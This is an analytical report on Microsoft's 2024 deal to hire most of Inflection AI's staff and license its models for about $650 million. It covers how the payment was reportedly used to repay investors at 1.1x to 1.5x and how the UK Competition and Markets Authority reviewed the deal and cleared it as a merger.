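# How Microsoft's 2024 Payment to Inflection AI Repaid the Startup's Investors

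## Inflection's funding and the agreements of March 2024

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a startup in Palo Alto, California, and agreed to pay the company about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive license to its AI models. Inflection reportedly used the money to give its investors between 1.1 and 1.5 times what they had invested. Inflection was not sold, and it continued operating under a new chief executive with a much smaller staff. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) nevertheless treated the arrangement as a merger, and cleared it in September 2024. Neither company published the prices, so most of the figures come from reporters' unnamed sources or a leaked internal document.

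### The company and its investors

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in early 2022. Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and sold it to Google in 2014, became chief executive. Simonyan, an AI researcher, became chief scientist. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of both Inflection and Microsoft and was an investor at Greylock, the venture capital firm that had incubated the startup. Inflection's product was Pi, a free chatbot that it launched in May 2023 as a supportive companion. The company trained Pi's large language models itself, and it raised so much money for its size because that training required expensive computing.

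The first round raised $225 million and became public in May 2022 through a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that Inflection described the money in the filing as an equity investment (cash in exchange for shares) but did not name the investors. NBC Connecticut noted that Inflection also did not disclose its valuation. A year later, Inflection AI (2023) named the investors in a press release: Greylock, Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Mike Schroepfer, Demis Hassabis, the musician will.i.am, Horizons Ventures and the hedge fund Dragoneer.

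That press release, dated 29 June 2023, announced the second round of $1.3 billion, nearly six times the size of the first, which brought the total raised to $1.525 billion. Microsoft, Hoffman, Gates, Schmidt and a new investor, the chipmaker Nvidia, led the round.

The $1.3 billion was a mix of cash and cloud credit and valued the company at $4 billion, a source told Nishant and Hu, who covered the round for Reuters. Cloud credit is a right to use a provider's computers up to a stated value, so an investor who contributes it provides a service in exchange for shares. Inflection did not disclose the split, according to Deccan Herald's *Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion from Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates and Nvidia*. In *This is Expensive Coffee*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler guessed that a large part of the total came from Microsoft, much of it as credits, and that Nvidia might have had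 a similar arrangement for chips. His guess conflicts in part with the reporting he quotes from the technology news site The Information, which said that Microsoft invested in both rounds but that the vast majority of the funding came from others. The size of the credit portion remains unknown, so the total cash Inflection received from its investors is unknown too.

Suleyman said at the time that most of the new funding would go into computing power. Inflection, which then had about 35 employees, was building a cluster of about 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave. By the fall of 2023, Hoffman and Suleyman were discussing the startup's uncertain future, according to Bloomberg's *Inside Startup Inflection AI’s 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025). In the week of the Microsoft deal, Suleyman told Bloomberg that Inflection had not found an effective business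 model.

### How startup investors are normally repaid

Shares in a startup are hard to sell because no stock exchange trades them, and a young company normally spends its cash on growth and pays no dividends. Investors therefore usually wait until another company buys the startup and the shareholders divide the price, or until the startup lists on a stock exchange and they can sell their shares to the public. The usual measure of their success is the return multiple, which is the money returned divided by the money invested, so a multiple of 1.5x means $1.50 back for each dollar. A license fee, by contrast, is ordinarily income for the company, and shareholders benefit directly only if the company decides to pass it on.

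Microsoft and Inflection made what this report calls a license-and-hire deal, in which a large company hires a startup's team and licenses its technology without buying the company. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* compared it to an "acqui-hire", the purchase of a startup to get its staff, except that here there was no acquisition. The form matters because of merger control, the laws under which authorities review, and can block, combinations of businesses. Those laws would have applied more clearly to a purchase of Inflection's shares than to a set of job offers and contracts.

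Microsoft told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that buying Inflection outright was not an option because a purchase would have produced no material synergies, according to the CMA's full decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The Information wrote that Microsoft did not want the hiring "to be seen as an acquisition". Both explanations may be true, since a buyer with no use for the product has little reason to take on the whole company, especially if it expects trouble from regulators.

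### The five agreements

The CMA's decision, published in October 2024, contains the most detailed public account of the contracts, although the CMA removed confidential passages, including every price. Paragraph 30 sets out five elements of the contracts.

Microsoft made individual offers to Inflection's employees and to one person who had not yet accepted an outstanding offer from Inflection. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. The CMA redacted the number of people who moved but described them as the vast majority of the workforce; press reports said that most of about 70 employees had moved. Microsoft stressed that no offer depended on anyone else's acceptance and that it required no minimum number of acceptances. Some employees stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere.

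Microsoft received a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement, along with a further grant whose content the CMA redacted. Under the non-exclusive license, Inflection kept ownership of its technology and could license it to anyone else.

Microsoft's reasons for wanting the license are less clear than what it covered. Press reports described a right to sell Inflection's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Inflection announced that its latest model, Inflection-2.5, would be available there. Microsoft, however, told the CMA that the license was legal protection, which let the people it hired use their know-how without the risk of litigation. A Microsoft source had already said something similar to The Information, in a passage that Siegler quotes. According to the source, the company feared lawsuits from Inflection's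 investors if former staff did similar work at Microsoft, and wanted the rights even if it never used the software. Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* reported that Nathan Benaich, founder of the venture firm Air Street Capital, questioned why Microsoft needed these models at all when it had access to OpenAI's. Microsoft's explanation to the CMA does little to answer him. If the license was mainly protection against lawsuits, its value depended much more on whom Microsoft was hiring than on how good the models were.

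For a separate sum, Inflection and its equity holders waived any claims against Microsoft over the soliciting and hiring of the staff. A company that loses nearly its whole team to a competitor may have grounds to sue, and its shareholders, who still hold stakes in the depleted business, may try to bring their own claims. Microsoft made the shareholders parties to the contract because a release signed by Inflection alone might not have covered those claims.

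The CMA describes the waiver as a condition precedent for the job offers and the other agreements, meaning that it had to be in place before they could take effect. The job offers did not depend on one another. The license, and therefore the license fee, also depended on the waiver. Microsoft thus needed the investors' consent, which is a plausible reason why the deal had to leave them reasonably content. This is an inference, since no published term makes the payout the price of their consent.

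Microsoft was lending to Inflection through a line of credit before 2024. Under the amended agreement, it increased the available balance and removed restrictions on how Inflection could use the funds, though the CMA deleted the details. According to The Information, the credit line was meant to help Inflection finance its operations and pay for Microsoft's services. Looser terms could matter to the investors even if none of the borrowed money went to them, because borrowing for running costs would let Inflection spare more of its other cash. Whether Inflection used the line in this way is not public.

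Microsoft agreed to set aside a team of the former Inflection employees to give Inflection ad hoc engineering and technical support for a limited period. Inflection still had to run Pi, and its new staff needed help from the people who had built it.

The CMA found that Microsoft also acquired access to computing clusters, but it did not publish the terms. Inflection had more computing capacity than its remaining staff could use, and Bloomberg reported in the same week that the company was trying to offload some of it and seeking a partial refund from CoreWeave. Any money paid for computing would be in addition to the sums usually quoted for the deal.

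### What Microsoft paid

The reported prices, set beside the five agreements, look like this:

| Agreement | Reported price | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | No separate figure | One unnamed source put the whole deal, including pay, above $1 billion |
| License | $620 million | Unnamed sources; later confirmed by the companies, though not on the record |
| Waiver | About $30 million, or $33 million | Unnamed sources for the lower figure; one press report for the higher |
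| Line of credit | $140 million | One unnamed source |
| Transition services | None | No price reported |

The Information published the first figures on 21 March 2024, two days after the announcement, and attributed them to a person involved in the deal. Bloomberg then reported the same prices for the license and the waiver, citing one person familiar with the transaction. The two outlets may have spoken to the same person, so Bloomberg's report may not independently confirm the figures.

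The $620 million license fee is better supported than the other figures. The following week, Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* reported that the companies had confirmed it. The article also says, after discussing the executives' pay, that both companies declined to comment on the record, so the confirmation was presumably informal. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* for fiscal year 2024 confirms that the company obtained a non-exclusive license from Inflection in March 2024, but gives no price.

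Published totals differ because sources report different amounts for the waiver. The Information and Bloomberg put it at about $30 million, which with the license fee makes $650 million. Fast Company put it at $33 million, which makes $653 million. The $3 million difference is unimportant and probably comes from rounding the higher figure down.

Neither total includes the line of credit, because a loan has to be repaid. However, the CMA cites a Microsoft slide of 12 March 2024 that included an amount for the line of credit in the expected total consideration (everything of value that the buyer would give). Adding the reported $140 million to the license fee and the waiver would give about $790 million, but this is only a rough guide to what the slide may have shown. The $140 million may be the full size of the renegotiated line, part of which Inflection already had, whereas the CMA describes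 an increase in the available balance.

A source with direct knowledge of the deal told Fast Company that it was likely worth more than $1 billion, including the pay of the executives and employees. If that estimate is right, subtracting $653 million leaves more than $347 million for pay. Some of that pay would come over several years, because Suleyman's package consisted of salary, performance bonuses and Microsoft stock that would vest over ten years. Microsoft owed this pay to the people it hired, not to Inflection, so the money could not fund the payout.

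A Microsoft source told the magazine that Suleyman's pay package was based partly on how much equity he owned in Inflection. If so, some of his pay at Microsoft may have compensated him for his stake as a founder, and the separate contracts make the distinction between paying an employee and paying a shareholder look clearer than it is.

### From letter of intent to announcement

The CMA removed the dates of the negotiations from its text, but the footnotes give a rough timeline. The CMA cites a letter of intent dated 1 March 2024 for a commitment by Microsoft and Inflection aimed at retaining the team. The companies were therefore already planning for the staff as a group, although each employee would later receive an individual offer. Microsoft's papers of 12 March include a presentation to its board that covered the waiver. A file for an Inflection board meeting is dated 13 March.

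The parties signed at least one agreement on 18 March. The CMA gives this date in a footnote to a passage on transition services, and elsewhere refers to the signing of the license, waiver, credit and transition agreements together, so the parties may well have signed all four that day. Microsoft announced the hiring on 19 March, 18 days after the letter of intent. Suleyman explained the deal to Inflection's employees on the same day, and Sean White, previously Mozilla's chief research and development officer, took over as chief executive.

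Hoffman had an interest on both sides of the deal. Fortune (2024) observed on the day of the announcement that he would no doubt have had to recuse himself if Microsoft had been acquiring Inflection, and that the deal's actual structure raised questions about how it came about. Microsoft told its shareholders that he took no part in the parts of board and committee meetings that reviewed and approved the transaction, and Maginative reported that he also stayed out of the vote on Inflection's board. Microsoft also disclosed that Greylock's entities and a company called Reprogrammed Interchange each held less than 10 percent of Inflection, and that he might be deemed to own their shares.

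## What investors were promised and whether the figures add up

### How the terms became public

On 19 March 2024, the day Microsoft announced the hiring, Hoffman wrote on LinkedIn that "all of Inflection's investors will have a good outcome today" and that he expected further upside. He thanked the early investors and named Greylock. Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*, said it was unclear whether the "good outcome" was financial. Siegler, in *What Was the Point of Inflection?*, took the post to mean that investors were getting money back, possibly from Inflection's own funds.

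The Information reported, citing a person briefed on the arrangement, that Inflection had told investors the license would return their full investment and more. The outlet could not establish the size of the payout or whether it would come in a lump sum. Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024) cited a source who said only that investors would get their money back and declined to describe how or when. Forbes, as quoted by Siegler, wrote that the license gave investors a path to recovering their money "over time".

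The return multiples and the prices came out on 21 March. Hu and Varghese, in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, reported for Reuters that Inflection was using the license fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors 1.5 times what they had invested. Their source gave no figure for anyone else. The Information's source, a person involved in the deal, gave figures of 1.5x for the first round, which included Greylock and Dragoneer, and 1.1x for the second, according to the extract in Siegler. The two reports are consistent because Reuters covered only the better-paid group. A second person told The Information that the license fee would "help provide" the return, so some of the money may have come from other sources.

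A source with direct knowledge of the deal gave Fast Company the same split the following week and described both returns as guaranteed. The magazine described the first round's return as an "upside return of $1.50 on every dollar", which almost certainly means $1.50 back in total. If it meant a profit of $1.50 on top of the original dollar, the first round alone would cost $562.5 million, or 2.5 times the amount invested, which is hard to reconcile with the magazine's description of the gains as nominal. All of these figures come from unnamed sources, some of whom may be the same people.

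### The $380 million buyback

The only figure for the size of the payout comes from an internal document shared with Fast Company. According to the document, Inflection anticipated paying $380 million to buy back existing shareholders' equity. The magazine wrote that part of Microsoft's $653 million "may" go to this purpose, so the figure is for a planned payment, not a completed one. The magazine's account of the document gives the guarantee as $1.50 for every dollar of equity and mentions no lower rate for the second round; the 1.1x figure came from the magazine's source.

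In a buyback, a company pays shareholders for their shares, and those who sell give up any claim on the company's later success. This seems to conflict with the first reports. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that existing investors would remain equity holders and keep the potential for future gains. Two people briefed on the arrangement told The Information that investors would keep their equity in addition to the payout, and so could profit if Inflection was later bought or went public.

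Both accounts can be true if Inflection bought back only some of the shares, either a portion of every investor's holding or the entire holdings of certain investors. At the $4 billion valuation of June 2023, $380 million would have bought 9.5 percent of the company. The price per share is not public, so that percentage only indicates scale, but a buyback of this size could have left the investors as owners. The plan may also have changed between the first reports and the document, or "buyback" may have been a loose word for a distribution of cash. No source describes a partial buyback, but it is the simplest reading because it does not require any of the sources to be wrong.

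### What the multiples would cost

At the reported multiples, the cost of repaying everyone in full would be:

- First round: $225 million × 1.5 = $337.5 million
- Second round: $1.3 billion × 1.1 = $1.43 billion
- Both rounds: $1.7675 billion

Microsoft's license fee and waiver payment came to about $653 million, or 43 cents for each dollar Inflection had raised. If the reported multiples applied to all the money in both rounds, the payment was roughly $1.11 billion too small to fund those returns by itself.

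The $380 million in the document is smaller still. It covers the whole first round at 1.5x and leaves $42.5 million, or about 3 percent of what the second round would need. If the whole buyback were paid at 1.5x, as the magazine's account of the document implies, it would repay about $253 million of investment, only slightly more than the first round. Either way, the document looks like a budget for repaying the first round and a small number of other shareholders, rather than everyone.

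### Where the rest could have come from

One possible source of the return is money that Inflection had not spent. The Information suggested that the company "likely hasn't spent much" of its capital and could use the cash to pay investors. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, later stated as fact that Inflection would pay investors from its gains "plus cash on hand", but cites no separate source for the cash.

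Unspent cash could hardly have filled the whole gap. Inflection would have needed to hold $1.11 billion in March 2024, or 73 percent of all the money it had raised, after two years of training models and while building a very large computing cluster. Paying out all its cash would also have left nothing to run the company on. Siegler noted that Inflection was reportedly trying to raise more money before the deal, which suggests that its reserves were not comfortable, although he too assumed that it still had a lot of money in the bank.

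The gap shrinks considerably if much of the second round was cloud credit. An investor who contributed credit that Inflection had not used could have taken it back or canceled it without being paid. Siegler inferred this within days of the announcement, writing that there was "potentially less to make whole". Nobody has reported how the parties treated the credit, so the table below is a hypothetical calculation. It assumes that the first round was all cash, that the multiples applied only to cash, and that Microsoft's full $653 million went to investors.

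| Cash in the second round | Payout at 1.5x and 1.1x | Shortfall after $653 million | Shortfall as a share of all cash raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,300 million (all of it) | $1,768 million | $1,115 million | 73% |
| $975 million (three quarters) | $1,410 million | $757 million | 63% |
| $650 million (half) | $1,053 million | $400 million | 46% |
| $325 million (one quarter) | $695 million | $42 million | 8% |

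There is no shortfall if cash made up no more than about $287 million, or 22 percent, of the second round. If half the round was in cash, Inflection would have needed $400 million from elsewhere, which is plausible for a company that had raised $875 million in cash, but would have been difficult. If Inflection kept some of Microsoft's payment to run the business, as the $380 million figure suggests, it would have needed even more from its reserves.

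Some investors may also have agreed to take nothing, though this is inference and there is some evidence against it. Hoffman wrote that all investors would do well, and The Information's source applied the 1.1x to investors in the second round without naming exceptions. Microsoft is the obvious candidate to have gone without a payout, because any money Inflection returned to it would have been Microsoft's own payment coming back. Nvidia, as a supplier, also had interests in Inflection beyond its shares. But leaving out Microsoft alone would not have brought the payout down to $653 million. That would have required excluding about $1.01 billion of the second round, far more than Microsoft's reported minority share of the funding.

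The $140 million line of credit makes little difference. Even if Inflection had drawn all of it to free up other cash for investors, the gap on the full amounts would have remained close to $1 billion, and Inflection would have had to repay the loan. The refund Inflection was seeking from CoreWeave might have helped, but Bloomberg gave no amount and did not connect it to the payout. Siegler noted that 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about $30,000 each would be worth $660 million, close to Microsoft's payment. That similarity explains little unless Inflection owned the chips, and Bloomberg described CoreWeave as Inflection's cloud provider, which suggests that Inflection was renting at least some of its capacity.

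Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* reported that the return included the investors' existing equity in Inflection as well as Microsoft's money. If so, a second-round investor might have received some cash and kept shares valued highly enough to bring the total to 1.1x. Even if Inflection had passed on all of Microsoft's payment, the retained shares would have had to be worth about $1.11 billion altogether, a high valuation for a company that had just lost its leaders and most of its staff. The report also conflicts with The Information's first account, in which the shares came on top of the payout.

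Timing could also explain some of the difference. If investors were to recover their money over time, as Forbes reported, the $380 million might have been only the first part, with later payments depending on Inflection's revenue. The most plausible explanation combines several of these elements: Inflection repaid the first round from the license fee, much of the second round was credit that needed no cash repayment, and unspent cash covered the rest. In this explanation, only the mix of cash and credit is reported as fact.

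### Who received the money

Reuters's source named only Greylock and Dragoneer as recipients. The other investors in the first round would have had the same claim to 1.5x. Microsoft invested in both rounds, so if it took part in the payout, its return would have been between 1.1x and 1.5x. An investor with equal amounts in each round would have received 1.3x. The amount each investor put in is not public, so the payouts can't be calculated in dollars.

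Even less is public about the founders and employees. Founders and staff usually get their shares for their work, so a promise of $1.50 per dollar invested would give them nothing on those shares. The document that Fast Company saw referred more broadly to existing shareholders, which could include them. The $42.5 million left over after the first round could in principle have gone to them, but no report says that it did. Suleyman's shares helped determine his pay at Microsoft. It is unknown whether Microsoft made similar allowances for Simonyan or for ordinary employees with shares, because neither company would discuss their compensation.

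### Hoffman's position

Hoffman had been a Microsoft director since 2017 and a Greylock partner since 2009, and he had co-founded Inflection, so he had opposing interests in the size of the license fee. A higher fee cost Microsoft's shareholders more but gave Inflection more money to repay its investors, including Greylock, which was in the group receiving the higher multiple.

However, he stayed out of the board's review, according to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024). The board continued to classify him as independent.

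The disclosure does little to help shareholders judge whether the price was fair. Under Microsoft's stated policy, its audit committee may approve a related-party transaction only if the terms are fair and as favorable as an unrelated company would offer. The proxy statement does not specify whether the committee applied this test to Inflection, and it gives neither the license fee nor any amount that Greylock or Hoffman stood to receive. It lists Greylock and Reprogrammed Interchange as each holding "less than 10 percent," which could mean a very small stake or one worth almost $400 million at the 2023 valuation.

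In December 2023, before the deal, the governance expert Nell Minow argued in a Fortune (2023) article on technology directors with AI investments that stepping out of particular briefings or votes was unlikely to cure their conflicts of interest, because AI affected every part of a company's operations and strategy. Hoffman had resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023, citing potential conflicts with Greylock's AI investments and his role at Inflection, as GeekWire recounted. He stayed on the board of Microsoft, which had invested in Inflection and competed with its chatbot.

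Minow's objection has some force. Hoffman reportedly stayed out of the votes on both boards, as conflict-of-interest rules usually require, but he had been discussing Inflection's future with Suleyman since the fall of 2023, and formal recusal does not cover such conversations. There is no public evidence that he influenced the price. Even NLPC, a campaign group that has urged shareholders to vote him off the board, has treated Microsoft's disclosure as adequate. Its *Does Reid Hoffman Have an Undisclosed Conflict of Interest* counted at least six filings in which Microsoft repeated the Inflection disclosure, and said the company should have met the same standard in a later deal with Anthropic. Hoffman announced in June 2026 that he would leave Microsoft's board later in the year to focus on Manas, his drug-discovery startup, according to Bloomberg's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave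 Microsoft’s Board* (2026).

### The returns against the $4 billion valuation

A 1.1x return meant a 10 percent gain for second-round investors, who had invested about nine months earlier at a $4 billion valuation. The first round's 1.5x return, over roughly 22 months, works out to about 25 percent a year if Inflection paid promptly. These are respectable returns for an ordinary investment, but venture capital investors expect most of their startups to fail and rely on a few that return many times the original stake. Bloomberg therefore called the return modest and contrasted it with the high hopes for the company a year earlier.

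The valuation is a poor measure of what investors lost, though, because it was set by investors, some of them paying partly in cloud credit, before the company failed to find a working business model. An ordinary sale for the same $653 million is a more useful comparison. Unless Inflection had other money to distribute, investors in such a sale would have lost more than half of what they put in. Compared with that, recovering everything with a small profit was a very good result, if it actually happened.

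The reports from March 2024 describe what investors had been promised or what Inflection was planning, and neither company appears to have confirmed since then that the payments were completed. Inflection's chief executive, Sean White, discussed the Microsoft deal in March 2025 in Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025). The published interview, which Tech Brew edited for length, does not mention the payout.

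White's account gives some idea of what the retained shares represent. Inflection had kept Pi running and was selling models that businesses could run on their own computers, which appealed to customers who could not let their data leave their networks. Hundreds of people were paying to use its models through an API, which lets outside software connect to them, and a wealth management company was using its technology internally. Inflection had also bought two small companies, BoostKPI and Jelled.ai. The purchases suggest that the payout left Inflection with some money, although Tech Brew did not report the prices and Inflection might have paid in shares.

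Inflection had also given up part of what made the $4 billion valuation conceivable, leaving shareholders with a smaller business and fewer ways to earn a large return. White said that the company would not join the race to build systems with hundreds of thousands of chips, and called the pursuit of artificial general intelligence a distraction for it. Inflection is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and White cited this as a reason for continuing to offer Pi for free.

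No later price for the shares has become public. The data aggregator Latka lists no funding round after 2023 and puts the workforce at about 63 people in 2026, close to the 70 or so who worked there before Microsoft's offers. Latka's data is not very reliable, since it lists White as the founder. It still shows the $4 billion valuation from 2023, which was set before the company lost the team that investors were paying for.

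## The UK review of 2024

The CMA sent Microsoft its first request for information about the deal on 22 March 2024, three days after the announcement. Its mergers intelligence staff had decided that the deal warranted an investigation. The CMA took its descriptions of the license, the waiver, the line of credit and the transition services from Microsoft's reply, so it did not have to rely on press reports.

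On 24 April the CMA invited comments from interested parties on whether the arrangements amounted to a merger. Its invitation, *Microsoft Corporation / Inflection AI Inquiry* (2024), named only the hiring and the non-exclusive license. The CMA opened its formal investigation on 16 July and cleared the arrangements on 4 September, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). It published the full text of the decision on 24 October.

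The case took so long to start partly because the deadline was extended twice, according to a footnote. UK law gives the CMA four months after a completed merger becomes public to refer it for an in-depth investigation, so the original deadline would have fallen in July. The parties failed to comply with formal information notices, which added the period from 9 May to 12 June, and an agreed extension of 20 working days moved the deadline to 20 September. The CMA did not disclose who was late or what information was missing.

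The investigation that began in July was a phase 1 review, an initial inquiry of up to 40 working days, after which the CMA either clears the deal or refers it for a longer investigation. The CMA collected internal documents from Microsoft, Suleyman and Inflection, questioned competitors and potential customers, and had Suleyman give its staff a "teach-in" on Inflection's business.

### What counts as a merger

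Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a merger requires two "enterprises" to "cease to be distinct", which happens when they come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business. It does not have to be a company, so Microsoft could acquire one without buying any Inflection shares. The deal must also pass a size test, based on either UK turnover or share of supply.

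The CMA judges whether a deal is a merger by its substance and not only its legal form. Ordinary hiring and equipment purchases are not mergers. The UK Supreme Court set out the test in 2015, in a case about the assets of SeaFrance, a ferry operator that had stopped trading. A buyer acquires an enterprise, rather than "bare assets", if it gets more than it could have got by hiring staff and buying equipment separately on the market, and if the extra benefit exists because the assets had already worked together in a business. An important sign is economic continuity, meaning that at least some of the old activities continue under the buyer.

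Under the CMA's existing guidance, employees alone could count as an enterprise if their know-how let an activity continue. The law firm Weil noted that the CMA had not applied this guidance to this kind of hiring deal before. Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Microsoft/Inflection Sets the Roadmap for CMA Analysis of "Acquihire" Transactions* (2024) called the decision the first that any competition authority had published on such a deal.

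### Microsoft's arguments and the CMA's answers

In a letter of 15 July, the day before the formal investigation began, Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "factors of production", separate inputs that another business had once used. It described Inflection as an AI studio whose two sides depended on each other: Pi demonstrated the technology to consumers, and sales to companies would pay for Pi. Microsoft had not continued that combined business, so in its view there was no economic continuity.

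The CMA answered that continuing part of a business was enough. It found that the former Inflection staff had continued at least the consumer side of the business at Microsoft, and that Inflection's plans for business customers had been preliminary and secondary. It also said that Microsoft had gained a team it could not have acquired piece by piece, with established projects, shared know-how and ways of working, that could start on Microsoft's products immediately.

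That argument is persuasive when nearly all of a company's staff move with two of its founders, although much of it would apply to any large group of colleagues hired together. The more specific evidence comes from Microsoft's board papers and from what Suleyman told Inflection's staff on 19 March. The CMA cites both as evidence of what the team would do at Microsoft, but it redacted the quotations, so outsiders cannot judge how clearly they support the finding.

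Microsoft also argued that the employees had each chosen to resign and accept an offer, which it considered normal in a competitive labor market. It contrasted this with a transfer under TUPE, the UK rules that move employees' contracts to a new owner along with the business. The CMA agreed that the old contracts had ended and that staff had signed new ones, but it did not think this mattered because the core of the team had still moved to Microsoft.

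To show that the staff had moved as a group, the CMA cited evidence including the waiver, which had to come before the job offers, and the companies' commitment to retaining the team. Its answer to the point that no minimum number of staff had to accept is weaker. The CMA said Microsoft's willingness to hire whoever accepted was consistent with strong competition for AI staff, but that fits Microsoft's account equally well.

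The CMA did not reject Microsoft's explanation that the license was protection against lawsuits. It noted that the license covered all of Inflection's intellectual property relevant to developing models and chatbots, and that the arrangements let the staff keep using what they had learned at Inflection. Microsoft's explanation may even have supported the CMA's case, because a buyer needs such protection mainly when the people it hires will do work similar to what they did before, which is close to what economic continuity means.

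The CMA was less consistent about whether it needed the license to find a merger. In paragraph 100 of the decision, it wrote that the team and its know-how would have been enough, and that the license reinforced the conclusion. In paragraph 103, it described the staff, the know-how and the license together as sufficient. CMA guidance from December 2025 cites paragraph 100 as an example, but includes "the accompanying licensing arrangements" in what was enough. A company that hired a whole team without taking a license could use that wording to argue that the Inflection decision does not cover it.

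Microsoft also stressed that Inflection had kept its products and intellectual property. On 26 August, Inflection announced a limit on free users' messages to Pi, to save computing capacity while it built its enterprise business. Four days later, Microsoft wrote to the CMA that the limit showed Inflection still controlled Pi's future.

The CMA published no separate reply to that message, but its view of the technology amounts to one. It thought that models and chatbots quickly become obsolete, and that existing intellectual property is unlikely to stay competitive without a skilled team to develop it. Inflection had kept the rights to its current products, but most of the people who could have built the next ones had gone to Microsoft. The CMA also counted Microsoft's access to the computing clusters as part of the deal, but did not need this to reach its conclusion.

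### How the deal met the 25% threshold

Inflection did not meet the turnover threshold, so the case depended on the share of supply. The merged enterprises had to supply at least 25 percent of some type of goods or services in the UK, and the deal had to increase that share. The CMA used visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, as measured by the web analytics company SimilarWeb, and published the results as ranges:

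| Chatbot | Share of UK visits to 14 selected chatbots |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60–70% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0–5% |
| Pi | 0–5% |
| Combined | 60–70% |

OpenAI's ChatGPT accounted for nearly all of the combined share. The CMA counted this share as Microsoft's because Microsoft's 2019 investment had allowed it to influence OpenAI's policy. The CMA was still investigating that partnership and had not decided whether it fell under merger control. Copilot and Pi together had at most 10 percent of the visits, so on this measure the CMA could review the Inflection deal only by including ChatGPT.

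Microsoft objected that the deal added nothing to its share of chatbot visits, because employees do not have a share of visits and Pi, its users and their data had all stayed with Inflection. It also criticized the data on visits, which missed mobile apps and chatbots built into other software and covered only chatbots that Microsoft had selected ad hoc for the CMA.

The CMA accepted that the data had limits, but it had wide discretion over what to measure and thought the missing chatbots were too small to matter. The figures support that view, because the missing chatbots would have needed 1.4 times as many visits as all 14 in the sample combined to bring a 60 percent share down to 25 percent. Using Pi's visits to measure a team that had left Pi is harder to defend. The CMA reasoned that the team had supplied chatbots through Pi before the deal and was now doing so by developing Copilot,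 and that Pi's visits just before the deal were the best available indication of its strength.

The government has since proposed to limit this discretion. Its consultation, *Refining our competition regime*, asked for views on making it more predictable which mergers the CMA can investigate. According to Paul, Weiss' *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*, the proposals would restrict the share of supply test to value, cost, price, quantity, capacity and number of workers. Website visits might count as a quantity, but the CMA would have to argue that they do. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reported in May 2026 that the King's Speech had included a Competition Reform Bill, although the government had not yet published its response to the consultation.

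### Why the CMA cleared the deal

Pi's small share was enough for the deal to count as a merger, because any increase in Microsoft's share was sufficient. The small size of that share was also the main reason the CMA cleared the deal. To refer the deal for an in-depth investigation, the CMA needed to find a realistic prospect that losing Inflection as a competitor would substantially lessen competition in consumer chatbots or in the models underneath them.

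Pi ranked tenth among the 14 chatbots and was much smaller than the ninth. Its visits barely grew between January and April 2024, while those of many competitors rose substantially. The share of Anthropic's Claude, for example, rose from 0–5% in February to 5–10% in March. The CMA also collected figures for monthly active users but could not calculate shares from them because some important companies were missing.

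A small company can still matter to competition if it is likely to grow or if it forces larger ones to improve. Inflection had invested heavily in the emotional intelligence of its chatbot, Pi, which it called EQ, and considered itself a leader in this area. Most competitors had no opinion on how good Pi was at this, partly because nobody had an objective way to measure it, and several said other chatbots had similar abilities. The CMA concluded that competitors could readily copy many of the features Inflection was developing if consumers came to value them.

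Microsoft's internal documents rarely mentioned Inflection, and the CMA found no evidence that Microsoft was responding to Inflection's plans. Inflection's offering for businesses was at an early stage, and the potential customers who spoke to the CMA saw nothing distinctive in it.

These findings are in some tension with the importance the CMA gave the team when it decided that a merger had taken place. Competitors also praised Inflection's engineers and its two leading founders. But a team can be valuable to the company that hires it without being essential to competition, and one source told the CMA that other teams were just as capable of developing Inflection's products.

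The CMA assessed the deal against the conditions that existed before it, because nobody had offered evidence for a different comparison. It therefore did not determine whether Inflection would have failed without Microsoft's money, or what its investors might have recovered if it had.

### Where the money appears

The passages of the CMA's decision that concern money or investors are these:

| Subject | What the CMA published | What it removed |
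|---|---|---|
| License | Microsoft paid a sum in US dollars | The sum and a further grant to Microsoft |
| Waiver | Inflection and its equity holders gave up claims for a separate sum | The sum and something else that Inflection did or agreed to do |
| Line of credit | Microsoft increased the available balance | The amount of the increase |
| Total consideration | There was an expected total, which included the line of credit | The total and its parts |
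| Job offers | The offers had a collective value | The rest of the sentence |
| Inflection's investors | The CMA spoke to some of them | Their names and nearly all of the section about them |
| Other steps Inflection took at the same time | There were three | All three |

The visible parts of the CMA's published text do not mention a payout, a buyback or a return to investors, and the published reasoning does not depend on one. The legal test concerns what Microsoft obtained. Inflection's later use of the money does not affect whether its former staff continued their work at Microsoft or how strongly Pi competed. The CMA relied on the existence and effects of the license and the waiver, and its published text does not discuss whether either price was reasonable or why the equity holders agreed.

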